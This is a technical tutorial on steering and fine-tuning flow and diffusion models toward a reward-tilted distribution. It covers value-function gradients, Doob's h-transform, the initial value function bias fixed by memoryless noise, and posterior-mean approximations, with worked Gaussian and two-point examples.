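# Steering or fine-tuning flow and diffusion models toward a reward: one target distribution, two uses

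## Flow models, diffusion models and the reward-tilted target

Flow models and diffusion models are closely related generative models used to produce images and video and to design proteins and small molecules. Both start from random noise and change it in many small steps until it resembles an item from the training data. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes this process as transporting probability mass from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the data distribution.

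A model trained this way imitates its data, but users often want something narrower, such as pictures that people like or proteins that bind a particular target. Suppose a reward function $r(x)$ scores finished samples. The task is to shift the output of a pretrained model, the base model, toward high scores without losing the realism it learned from data. The usual target distribution is the base model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

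### From noise to data

Training begins with a recipe for spoiling data. Take a data item $I_1$, draw Gaussian noise $I_0$ of the same shape, and mix the two:

$$I_t = \alpha_t I_0 + \beta_t I_1, \qquad \alpha_0=\beta_1=1,\quad \alpha_1=\beta_0=0.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the data item. Such a mixture is called a stochastic interpolant, an idea that *Stochastic Interpolants* (Albergo, Boffi and Vanden-Eijnden, 2023) develops for more general endpoints. A common choice is the straight line $\alpha_t = 1-t$, $\beta_t = t$, which the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 uses, according to *Score-Regularized Joint Sampling with Importance Weights for Flow Matching* (2025). We write $p_t$ for the density of $I_t$.

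The interpolant cannot generate anything by itself, because building $I_t$ requires the data item in the first place. A sampler needs a rule that depends only on the current noisy state $x$. Each pair $(I_0, I_1)$ has a velocity $\dot I_t = \dot\alpha_t I_0 + \dot\beta_t I_1$ (a dot means a time derivative), which on the straight line is just $I_1 - I_0$. Many pairs pass through the same $x$ at the same time, heading in different directions, and the rule is to average over them:

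$$b_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[\dot I_t \mid I_t = x].$$

This vector field is called the drift, or velocity. Albergo and colleagues proved that the densities obey the continuity equation $\partial_t p_t + \nabla\cdot(b_t p_t) = 0$, which describes how density changes as mass moves with velocity $b_t$. So a point that starts as Gaussian noise and follows the ordinary differential equation (ODE) $\dot x_t = b_t(x_t)$ is a sample from the data distribution at $t=1$.

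Nobody can compute that average directly for images. Regression finds it anyway, because the function that minimises a squared error is the conditional mean. The training loss is

$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat b_t(I_t) - \dot I_t\big\|^2\,dt,$$

and one training step draws a data item, a noise vector and a time, forms $I_t$, and adjusts the network $\hat b_t$ so that its output moves closer to $\dot I_t$. No trajectory has to be simulated.

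For example, suppose the data are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the path is a straight line, and the sampler is at $x=0.25$ when $t=0.5$. By Bayes' rule, the endpoint is $+1$ with probability 0.73 and $-1$ with probability 0.27, so its mean is about 0.46. The drift is the remaining distance to that mean divided by the remaining time, $(0.46-0.25)/0.5 \approx 0.42$.

### The score, and sampling with added noise

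The score is the gradient $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, which points towards regions where noisy samples are denser. When $I_0$ is Gaussian it equals $-\mathbb{E}[I_0 \mid I_t = x]/\alpha_t$, in other words the best guess of the noise in $x$, with its sign flipped and its size rescaled. Substituting this into the definition of the drift gives

$$b_t(x) = \frac{\dot\beta_t}{\beta_t}\,x + \alpha_t\Big(\frac{\dot\beta_t}{\beta_t}\alpha_t - \dot\alpha_t\Big)\nabla\log p_t(x),$$

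a formula that Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, use to treat flow models and diffusion models as one family. On the straight line it rearranges to $\nabla\log p_t(x) = (t\,b_t(x) - x)/(1-t)$. A flow model's network usually predicts the velocity and a diffusion model's network usually predicts the noise, and arithmetic converts one into the other with no retraining. That is why a method designed for one kind of model normally carries over to the other.

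The diffusion literature tends to arrive at the score differently. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts from a random process that gradually turns data into noise and then runs it backwards, which requires the score. Time in that paper therefore goes from data to noise, the opposite of the convention here.

Knowing the score also allows sampling with fresh noise at every step. The stochastic differential equation (SDE) is

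$$dX_t = b_t(X_t)\,dt + \sigma_t\,dB_t + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(X_t)\,dt,$$

where $X_0$ is Gaussian noise, $B_t$ is Brownian motion and $\sigma_t \ge 0$ is a noise level that the user picks. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ recovers the ODE. Whatever the choice, $X_t$ has density $p_t$ at every time, so all these samplers share the same marginals. The proof in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) takes a few lines. It writes down the Fokker–Planck equation, which tracks the density of a noisy process. The added noise contributes a spreading term $\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\Delta p_t$. The added drift contributes $-\nabla\cdot\big(\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,p_t\nabla\log p_t\big)$, which is $-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\Delta p_t$ because $p_t\nabla\log p_t = \nabla p_t$. The two cancel and leave the continuity equation.

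The samplers have equal marginals but different joint distributions, as *Fast Sampling for Flows and Diffusions* (2026) points out. With $\sigma_t=0$ the starting noise completely determines the finished sample, while with large $\sigma_t$ it has little effect. They also respond differently to error. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues sampled one base model both ways and scored the images with HPSv2, a learned model of human preference. The ODE images averaged 17.89 and images from a heavily noised SDE averaged 16.19. In theory the two averages should agree, so the gap comes from finite step sizes and errors in the network. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests that adding noise may improve sample diversity, but it did not in this comparison (the diversity score was 53.60 with noise and 56.53 without).

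### The endpoint posterior and flow maps

A noisy state is usually compatible with many clean samples, whose distribution $p_{1|t}(\cdot \mid x)$ is called the endpoint posterior. In the toy case above, it is $+1$ with probability 0.73 and $-1$ with probability 0.27. At $t=0$ it is the entire data distribution, since pure noise carries no information about the data, and by $t=1$ it has shrunk to the single point $x$. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) shows draws from this posterior for noised photographs. The draws visibly differ at $t=0.2$ and are nearly identical at $t=0.4$. The drift gives the posterior's mean, which on the straight line is $x + (1-t)\,b_t(x)$, but does not directly give its spread. The mean can be a poor substitute for a sample. In the toy case it is 0.46, which is not a possible data point. For the SDE, the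 distribution of $X_1$ given $X_t=x$ depends on $\sigma_t$. It agrees with the interpolant's endpoint posterior under the noise schedule $\sigma_t^2 = 2\alpha_t\big(\alpha_t\dot\beta_t/\beta_t - \dot\alpha_t\big)$, which is called memoryless because it makes the finished sample independent of the initial noise. On the straight line this schedule is $\sigma_t^2 = 2(1-t)/t$, which is infinite at the start and zero at the end.

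Integrating the ODE takes one or more network evaluations per step, and the total number of function evaluations (NFE) can reach the hundreds. A flow map is a network trained to skip these steps. Given the state $x$ at time $s$, $X_{s,u}(x)$ returns the state the ODE would reach at time $u$. Its training losses require that very short jumps agree with the drift, and that a jump from $s$ to $u$ lands in the same place as two shorter jumps through an intermediate time. Flow maps are deterministic. In the toy case, a perfect flow map always returns $+1$ from $x=0.25$ because ODE trajectories cannot cross zero, even though the endpoint posterior gives $-1$ a probability of more than one quarter. A stochastic flow map takes extra noise as input, so it can return random draws from the posterior.

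### The tilted distribution

Asking a model simply to maximise the expected reward has an unattractive answer, which is to put all probability on the highest-scoring sample. Uehara and colleagues, in their 2024 tutorial, warn that the result can stray far from the pretrained model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues add that a learned reward is itself a neural network, with inputs that fool it into high scores. The standard remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log(q/p_{\text{base}})]$, which is zero when $q$ equals the base distribution and grows as the two part. The problem becomes

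$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}),$$

and its solution is the tilted distribution

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x)}\big].$$

To see why, insert $p^*$ into the definition of the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] + \log Z.$$

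The objective equals $\big(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)\big)/\lambda$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$, the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $q = p^*$. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the same target in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, with $\alpha$ for $1/\lambda$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which aligns language models with people's preferences, also has this target.

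The reward multiplier $\lambda$ controls how strongly the target distribution favors high-reward samples. Suppose the base model makes only two pictures: a dull one 90% of the time, with reward 0, and a striking one 10% of the time, with reward 1.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the striking picture | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | 58% | 0.69 |
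| 5 | 94% | 1.96 |

Tilting multiplies the odds of the striking picture by $e^\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the base model's probabilities still dominate, and at $\lambda=5$ they have little effect. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target distribution, because $Z$ cancels it. Tilting can make rare samples common, but a sample with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability at any $\lambda$.

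Real models show the same trade-off. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on a reward called ImageReward with $\lambda$ at 1000, 2500 and 12500. The HPSv2 score of the model's ODE samples rose from 17.89 before fine-tuning to 23.29, 24.12 and 24.49, while the diversity score fell from 56.53 to 43.10, 39.88 and 37.24. Potaptchik and colleagues also used ImageReward, with a different model and method, and set $\lambda$ to 1, 2.5 and 5. When comparing papers, measured reward and diversity are therefore a better guide than $\lambda$ to how far a model has moved.

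### Conditioning as a special case

Suppose a classifier gives the probability $p(c\mid x)$ that image $x$ belongs to class $c$. Choose $r(x) = \log p(c \mid x)$ and $\lambda=1$. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,p(c \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x \mid c).$$

When the reward is $\log p(c\mid x)$ and its multiplier is 1, the tilted distribution is exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on class $c$. A larger multiplier raises $p(c\mid x)$ to a higher power, which more strongly favours images that the classifier assigns to $c$ with high probability. This is often useful, but the result is no longer the conditional distribution.

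Inverse problems have the same form. The observation is $y = \mathcal{A}(x) + n$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is a known measurement, such as blurring an image or deleting part of it, and $n$ is noise. The reward is $r(x) = \log p(y\mid x)$, which for Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ is $-\|y-\mathcal{A}(x)\|^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant. The tilted distribution is then the posterior over clean images given the observation. The standard example is filling in a missing region of a photograph. In the 2025 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues give an example from protein design, where the task is to build a stable scaffold around a fragment whose function depends on its shape.

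Conditioning on an event such as "the score exceeds some threshold" works the same way. The probability of the event given $x$ is 1 or 0, so the reward is $0$ or $-\infty$, and tilting removes every sample that doesn't exceed the threshold while preserving the relative odds of the rest. Tilting can also be written as conditioning if the reward has a maximum $r_{\max}$. If each sample gets a coin toss that lands heads with probability $e^{\lambda(r(x)-r_{\max})}$, conditioning on heads gives the tilted distribution for the original reward. In the two-picture example at $\lambda=5$, the striking picture always gets heads and the dull one gets heads 0.7% of the time, so 94% of the heads are striking pictures, as in the table. Keeping only the samples that get heads is therefore an exact sampler, but it discards about 89% of samples even in this example.

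### Reward models, measures and the two uses

Four learned rewards recur in the image experiments:

- ImageReward scores how well an image suits its text prompt and how good it looks, and its training data are human comparisons.
- HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) predicts which of several images for a prompt people would prefer.
- PickScore does the same job, trained on choices that users of an image-generation website made between pairs of pictures.
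- Aesthetic Score, usually from the LAION aesthetic predictor, rates how attractive an image is without looking at the prompt.

Three measures check what a reward may miss:

- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of a classifier, and lower is better.
- GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the objects, counts, colours and positions that its prompt names.
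- DreamSim diversity, the diversity score in the results above, is the average distance between features of different images for the same prompt, and higher means more varied.

Some scores serve as the reward in one paper and as an evaluation measure in another. Potaptchik and colleagues use HPSv2 as the reward in some experiments, while Domingo-Enrich and colleagues train with ImageReward and use HPSv2 as a held-out measure. A rise in a score not used in training is better evidence of real improvement than a rise in the reward, although all of these preference models were trained on broadly similar human judgements and may share the same errors.

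A reward applies only to finished samples, but a sampler has to set its direction while the sample is still noisy. The value function extends the reward to noisy samples by taking the log of the expected exponentiated reward over the endpoint posterior. Steering changes the sampling process at inference time and leaves the model's weights fixed. Fine-tuning trains the weights further so that ordinary sampling yields the tilted distribution.

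## The value gradient that both uses share

In symbols, the value function of a noisy state $x$ at time $t$ is

$$V_t(x) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(I_1)} \mid I_t = x\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the endpoint posterior. The value of a finished sample is its reward, $V_1(x) = r(x)$. Pure noise leaves every data item as likely as before, so $V_0$ equals $\log Z$ everywhere, with $Z$ the normalising constant of the tilted distribution.

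*Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the value function intuitively as the average reward a state will return in the future. This is roughly right, but the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards. In the toy data of $+1$ and $-1$, at $x=0.25$ and $t=0.5$, the posterior gives $-1$ a probability of 0.27. If $-1$ earns a reward of 1 and $+1$ a reward of 0, the average future reward is 0.27, while $V_t(x) = \log(0.73 + 0.27e) \approx 0.38$. A state with a small chance of an excellent outcome can therefore have a higher value than a state that is sure of a mediocre one.

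### Noising the tilted distribution

Suppose for a moment that samples from the tilted distribution $p^*$ were available, and that someone noised them with the usual recipe $I_t = \alpha_t I_0 + \beta_t I_1$. Write $p^*_t$ for the density of the result and $p_{t|1}(x\mid y)$ for the density of noisy states made from the clean sample $y$. Then

$$p^*_t(x) = \int p_{t|1}(x\mid y)\,p^*(y)\,dy = \frac1Z\int p_{t|1}(x\mid y)\,p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}\,dy.$$

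By Bayes' rule, $p_{t|1}(x\mid y)\,p_{\text{base}}(y) = p_t(x)\,p_{1|t}(y\mid x)$. The factor $p_t(x)$ comes out of the integral, and what remains inside is the expectation that defines the value function:

$$p^*_t(x) = \frac1Z\,p_t(x)\,e^{V_t(x)}.$$

So the tilted distribution remains tilted at every noise level, with $V_t$ in place of the reward. Holderrieth and colleagues use the same identity to interpret $e^{V_t(x)}$ as proportional to the ratio of the noisy state $x$'s density under the tilted distribution to its density under the base model.

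Taking the log and then the gradient removes $Z$ and leaves a simple rule for the scores:

$$\nabla\log p^*_t(x) = \nabla\log p_t(x) + \nabla V_t(x).$$

A sampler needs a drift, and the drift is a linear function of the score. With the shorthand $\eta_t = \alpha_t\big(\alpha_t\dot\beta_t/\beta_t - \dot\alpha_t\big)$, the earlier conversion formula reads $b_t(x) = (\dot\beta_t/\beta_t)\,x + \eta_t\nabla\log p_t(x)$. It holds for any data distribution as long as the noise is Gaussian, so it holds for $p^*$ too. Replacing one score with the other gives the central result:

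$$b^*_t(x) = b_t(x) + \eta_t\,\nabla V_t(x).$$

The ODE $\dot x_t = b^*_t(x_t)$, started from ordinary Gaussian noise, ends in a sample from $p^*$. Papers usually write the correction as $\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla V_t$ because the memoryless noise schedule is $\sigma_t^2 = 2\eta_t$. The ODE itself contains no noise, so $\sigma_t^2/2$ is only a coefficient that $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ fix.

There is a second expression for the same drift, which needs no gradient. Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, prove that

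$$b^*_t(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\dot I_t\,e^{r(I_1)}\mid I_t=x\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(I_1)}\mid I_t=x\big]}.$$

The base drift is the unweighted average velocity of the noise–data pairs that pass through $x$, and the new drift is the same average with each pair weighted by its exponentiated reward. Comparing the two shows that the value gradient is the reward-weighted mean of the endpoint posterior minus its ordinary mean, with the difference multiplied by $\beta_t/\alpha_t^2$.

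In the toy case, the weights are $0.73$ for $+1$ and $0.27e = 0.73$ for $-1$. Since they are equal, the weighted mean endpoint is 0 and the drift is $(0-0.25)/0.5 = -0.5$. The base drift at this state was $+0.42$, so the reward adds a correction of $-0.92$, which reverses the drift's direction. Differentiating $V_t$ directly also gives $-0.92$, since $\eta_t = 1$ at this time.

The correction does not grow in proportion to the reward. Raising the reward at $-1$ from 1 to 4 makes the correction $-2.73$, only about three times as large, because the weighted mean cannot go below $-1$. Multiplying a computed gradient by four is therefore not the same as setting $\lambda$ to 4.

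### The same correction from random trajectories

Probabilists derive this result with Doob's h-transform, which reweights whole trajectories of an SDE. The base model's SDE has drift $f_t = b_t + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$. If we run it many times and give each trajectory the weight $e^{r(X_1)}$, the weighted trajectories also follow an SDE, with the same noise but a different drift.

To find the new drift, look at a short step of length $\delta$ from $x$ to $x'$. In the base process $x'$ is Gaussian with mean $x+\delta f_t(x)$ and variance $\sigma_t^2\delta$. Reweighting multiplies the probability of the step by the expected weight of a trajectory that goes on from $x'$, divided by the expected weight from $x$. With $V_t(x) = \log\mathbb{E}[e^{r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x]$ for the SDE, the factor is

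$$e^{V_{t+\delta}(x')-V_t(x)} \approx e^{\nabla V_t(x)\cdot(x'-x)}$$

up to terms that do not affect the mean at this order. Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean by the variance times the slope, here $\sigma_t^2\,\delta\,\nabla V_t(x)$. The reweighted process is therefore

$$dX^*_t = \Big[b_t(X^*_t) + \tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(X^*_t) + \sigma_t^2\,\nabla V_t(X^*_t)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dB_t.$$

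Under memoryless noise, the SDE contains $\sigma_t^2\nabla V_t$ and the ODE contains half of that, because the SDE has an additional score term. The tilted drift $b^*_t$ contributes $\eta_t\nabla V_t$ to both, and the tilted score contributes another $\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla V_t$ to the SDE. These two contributions are equal under memoryless noise. At any other noise level, the SDE whose marginals are $p^*_t$ has the correction $\big(\eta_t + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\big)\nabla V_t$, with $V_t$ taken from the endpoint posterior.

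Doob's transform uses the SDE's own value function, while the derivation by noising uses the interpolant's. The two functions agree under memoryless noise because the endpoint distributions then match, as Meta Flow Maps proves. Under other noise levels they generally differ, which causes most of the problems described below.

### One field, computed or learned

The correction depends only on the current state and the time, not on the path the sample took to get there or which sample is being drawn. The same formula therefore works for both steering and fine-tuning.

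Steering computes $b_t(x)$ with the pretrained network, estimates $\nabla V_t(x)$ at the current state, adds the two with the right coefficient and takes a step. It needs the gradient only at the states the sample visits. It doesn't keep the estimates, so the next sample can use a different reward.

Like $b_t$, $b^*_t$ is a function that takes a state and a time and returns a velocity, so a network that can represent one can usually represent the other. Fine-tuning trains the network by regression on estimates of $b^*_t(x)$ over many states and times. This stores the correction in the weights, so sampling takes the same amount of compute as it did before fine-tuning. If both were exact, a steered sampler and a fine-tuned model that started their ODEs from the same noise would return the same picture.

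The fine-tuned network's drift is still the velocity field of an ordinary interpolant, now between Gaussian noise and $p^*$. The usual formula therefore still converts velocity to score, and the user can sample with or without adding noise at each step.

### A Gaussian example worked in full

The numbers below come from a case simple enough to solve by hand, not from a published experiment. Let the base model be the standard normal $N(0,1)$, with the straight line $\alpha_t = 1-t$, $\beta_t = t$ and the reward $r(x)=x$. The target density is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}e^x$, so the target is $N(1,1)$.

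The noisy states have distribution $N(0,s^2)$ with $s^2 = t^2+(1-t)^2$. Given $I_t = x$, the endpoint is normal with mean $tx/s^2$ and variance $(1-t)^2/s^2$. The log of the expected exponential of a normal variable is its mean plus half its variance, so

$$V_t(x) = \frac{t\,x}{s^2} + \frac{(1-t)^2}{2s^2}, \qquad \nabla V_t(x) = \frac{t}{s^2}.$$

At $t=1$ this is $V_1(x)=x$, the reward, and at $t=0$ it is the constant $\frac12 = \log Z$. On the straight line $\eta_t = \sigma_t^2/2 = (1-t)/t$. The correction to the ODE is therefore

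$$\frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{t}{s^2} = \frac{1-t}{s^2}.$$

It equals 1 at the start, rises to about 1.21 near $t=0.29$, returns to 1 at $t=0.5$, and falls to 0 at the end. At $t=0$ the coefficient is infinite and the gradient is zero, although their product is finite, so code that computes the two factors separately has to avoid that point. The reward-weighted average does not have this problem.

The base drift is $(2t-1)x/s^2$, so the full equation is

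$$\dot x_t = \frac{(2t-1)\,x_t + (1-t)}{s^2},$$

and its solution is $x_t = s_t x_0 + t$, where $s_t$ is the positive root of $s^2$. Without the correction the solution is $s_t x_0$. Since $s_1 = 1$, the base model returns $x_0$ and the corrected one returns $x_0+1$. Every sample has moved by exactly 1, and the whole distribution has become $N(1,1)$.

The corrections add up to only $\int_0^1 (1-t)/s^2\,dt = \pi/4 \approx 0.79$, not 1. The base drift supplies the rest by changing the distance between neighbouring trajectories. By the end, it multiplies a displacement made at time $t$ by $1/s_t$, which is at least 1, and it multiplies any error in the correction by the same factor.

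### The bias from ordinary starting noise

In Doob's transform, reweighting by $e^{r(X_1)}$ changes how trajectories move. It also changes where they start, because some starting points lead to better samples than others. The reweighted starting points have density proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{V_0(x)}$, so starting from ordinary noise is right only if $V_0$ is constant.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found that a natural way of fine-tuning runs straight into this. They add a control $u$ to the base SDE, so that the drift gains the term $\sigma_t u(X_t,t)$, and choose it to maximise

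$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(X_1) - \int_0^1 \tfrac12\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt\Big].$$

The penalty equals the KL divergence between controlled and base trajectories that share a starting point. It looks like the KL penalty that defines the tilted distribution, and the best control is indeed $\sigma_t\nabla V_t$, which is Doob's correction. But the controlled process still starts from $p_0$. Its starting points and endpoints have the joint distribution

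$$p^*(X_0,X_1) = p_{\text{base}}(X_0,X_1)\,\exp\big(r(X_1) + V(X_0,0)\big).$$

Here $V(x,t) = -V_t(x)$, because control theory uses costs instead of rewards. The extra term divides by the expected exponentiated reward from each starting point, so each starting point keeps its original share of samples and the reward can only shift probability among the endpoints reachable from it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues named this the initial value function bias. If sampling adds no noise after $X_0$, each $X_0$ leads to only one $X_1$, so the two terms in the exponent cancel and fine-tuning has no effect. Language models don't have this problem because their sampling does not begin with a noise variable that partly determines the answer.

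The Gaussian example shows how large the bias can be. With a constant noise level $\sigma$, $X_0$ and $X_1$ have correlation $\rho = e^{-\pi\sigma^2/4}$ under the base process. The optimally controlled process then produces $N(1-\rho^2, 1)$ instead of $N(1,1)$. The third column of the table lists the mean $1-\rho^2$.

| Noise during fine-tuning | Correlation of $X_0$ and $X_1$ | Mean, sampled with the same noise | Mean, sampled with the ODE |
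|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| memoryless | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows a further problem, which arises when the fine-tuned model is sampled without noise. Most people sample flow models this way, so after fine-tuning they convert the learned SDE drift into a velocity with the standard formula and run the ODE. At $\sigma=2$ the bias from the starting noise has almost gone, but the converted model moves samples by only 0.37. The learned drift is correct for an SDE with that much noise, but the standard formula no longer recovers the correct velocity from it.

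### Why fine-tuning needs the memoryless schedule

Earlier work tried to correct the bias by training a second model to produce the tilted starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead change the noise added during sampling. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are independent under the base process, the expected exponentiated reward is the same from every starting point, so $V_0$ is constant. Integrating out $X_0$ then gives $p^*(X_1)\propto p_{\text{base}}(X_1)\,e^{r(X_1)}$.

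They also work out which noise schedules achieve independence. Write $\sigma_t^2 = 2\eta_t + \chi_t$. The condition, for every later time $t$, is

$$\lim_{t'\to0^+}\;\beta_{t'}\exp\Big(-\int_{t'}^{t}\frac{\chi_s}{2\alpha_s^2}\,ds\Big) = 0.$$

Setting $\chi_t = 0$ satisfies the condition because $\beta_0=0$, and any noisier schedule also satisfies it. On the straight line, a bounded noise level cannot completely erase the starting point, because $2\eta_t$ grows like $2/t$ near the start.

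So a family of schedules removes the bias. But their theorem shows that the fine-tuned model produces the tilted distribution under every choice of sampling noise, including none, only if this control problem uses $\sigma_t^2 = 2\eta_t$.

Running the process backwards shows why this value is special. The base SDE in reverse, from data to noise, has the drift

$$-b_t(x) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x) = -\frac{\dot\beta_t}{\beta_t}\,x + \Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}-\eta_t\Big)\nabla\log p_t(x).$$

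When $\sigma_t^2=2\eta_t$, the drift of the reversed process has no score term, so the process only rescales the sample and adds noise, in the same way for any data. Reweighting trajectories by $e^{r(X_1)}$ changes only the distribution of its starting points, from $p_{\text{base}}$ to $p^*$. At each time, the reweighted trajectories are therefore ordinary noised samples from $p^*$, and the usual conversion between velocity and score remains valid. With any other schedule, the reversed drift still contains the base model's score.

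Domingo-Enrich and colleagues demonstrate the theorem on a one-dimensional flow model. Two fine-tuning runs with constant noise end in visibly wrong distributions, while the run with memoryless noise matches the tilted distribution. They made a similar comparison on an image model at $\lambda=12500$, with ImageReward as the reward. The model fine-tuned and sampled at $\sigma_t=1$ averaged 0.009 on that reward, while the model that used memoryless noise for both averaged 0.882. The first model was also more diverse (41.33 against 34.50), as expected of a model that had moved less from its base. With ODE sampling the gap in reward was smaller, 0.454 against 0.778. This last comparison needs some caution because the paper lists the same HPSv2 and diversity scores, 23.29 and 43.10, for the $\sigma_t=1$ model as for memoryless fine-tuning at $\lambda=1000$.

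For diffusion models, the memoryless schedule is the continuous-time version of DDPM, the original sampler for denoising diffusion models, which adds fresh noise at every step. Flow models and DDIM, the more popular diffusion sampler, usually run without noise. When they do, they need an explicit switch to the memoryless schedule for training.

The theorem covers fine-tuning with this control objective, and Adjoint Matching is one algorithm for that training. The theorem does not require memoryless noise for steering. A steered ODE that takes $V_t$ from the endpoint posterior already has a constant $V_0$. Tilt Matching also avoids the issue, because it regresses on noised samples and never sets up a controlled SDE. Noise and data must still be independent. If pretraining had paired each data item with a particular noise vector, $V_0$ would vary and ordinary starting noise would again be wrong.

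### What the derivation assumes

Both Domingo-Enrich and colleagues and Potaptchik and colleagues assume a perfect base model. With a real network, the ODE's output, the SDE's output and the data have slightly different distributions, so "the base model's distribution" is ambiguous. Controlling the SDE tilts the distribution of the SDE's output, while using an endpoint posterior learned from data tilts a distribution closer to that of the data.

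The derivation also assumes continuous time, and memoryless noise needs small steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used 40 steps in the comparison of ODE and SDE images described earlier. With 10 steps, the HPSv2 averages were 14.92 under the ODE and 7.37 under memoryless noise, and with 100 steps they were 18.20 and 18.43. The gap at 40 steps therefore came mostly from the step size, not from errors in the network. Fine-tuning that simulates memoryless trajectories needs enough steps, even if users later sample with the ODE.

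Finally, the formulas need the exact value function. For a steered SDE that takes $K$ steps and estimates the gradient from $N$ posterior samples at each one, Potaptchik and colleagues show that the KL divergence from the sampler's output to the target is at most a constant times $1/K + 1/N$. Their proof assumes a bounded reward and a noise level that stays between two positive constants. The memoryless schedule on the straight line violates the noise condition at both ends, so for that sampler the bound is a guide to how errors shrink, not a guarantee. In the Gaussian example, the endpoint posterior has a formula and the gradient can be written in one line. There is no such formula for images, so a sampler must use the pretrained network's outputs to estimate $\nabla V_t(x)$ from the clean samples consistent with $x$.

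## Estimating the value gradient from a noisy sample

Steering and fine-tuning both need $\nabla V_t(x)$ at many noisy states, but one evaluation of the pretrained network gives only the mean of the endpoint posterior. Learning more about the posterior takes more evaluations, which Potaptchik and colleagues identify as the bottleneck in both uses.

The methods that use the least compute replace the posterior with a single point or a Gaussian, which biases the gradient. Simulating many final samples from each noisy state removes most of the bias but can multiply the compute needed for sampling by more than a thousand. Stochastic flow maps shift much of that compute to training, so each final sample takes one network evaluation.

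### Replacing the posterior with its mean

Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), a method for inverse problems, treats the posterior as if all its probability sat at the mean. *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the formula for that mean, which in the present notation is

$$D_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[I_1\mid I_t=x] = \frac{x+\alpha_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x)}{\beta_t}.$$

The value function is then $V_t(x)\approx r(D_t(x))$, and automatic differentiation gives its gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network and the reward. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) notes that the backward pass can add significantly to running time and memory for large models, and that the approximation may become inaccurate at high noise levels.

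A small calculation shows how wrong the result can be. Take data at $-1$ and $+1$ with equal probability, as before, and the reward $r(x)=x^2$. Both data points earn a reward of 1, so tilting changes nothing, $V_t(x)=1$ at every state, and the true gradient is 0 everywhere. At $\alpha_t=\beta_t=0.5$ the posterior mean is $\tanh(2x)$, and the shortcut gives

$$\nabla \tanh^2(2x) = 4\tanh(2x)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(2x),$$

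which is about 1.45 at $x=0.25$. The coefficient $\eta_t$ is 1 at this time, so a steered sampler would add 1.45 to a base drift of 0.42 when it should add nothing.

The shortcut is wrong because it scores a point that is not a possible sample. At $x=0.25$ the mean is 0.46, which has a reward of 0.21, and increasing $x$ raises that reward. The constant reward $r(x)=1$ agrees with $x^2$ on both data points and defines the same target, but with it the shortcut correctly gives 0. The shortcut's answer therefore depends on the reward between data points. For photographs, these in-between points are blurry averages, which may be absent from a preference model's training data.

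When the data are split equally, the false correction does not change the final samples, because it is symmetrical and every sample still ends at the data point on its own side of zero. But if 90% of the data are at $+1$ and 10% at $-1$, the target is still the base distribution, so 10% of the samples should end at $-1$. When the steered ODE is integrated numerically, only about 2% do.

The shortcut works better when the reward is weak and nearly linear across the posterior. The Jacobian of $D_t$ is the posterior covariance times $\beta_t/\alpha_t^2$, which is the correct factor for a small linear reward. For the earlier toy reward, 1 at $-1$ and 0 at $+1$, using the straight line $r(x)=(1-x)/2$ in the shortcut gives a correction of $-0.79$, while the true value is $-0.92$. The shortcut is exact in the worked Gaussian example. The error also shrinks late in sampling, when the posterior is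 almost a point.

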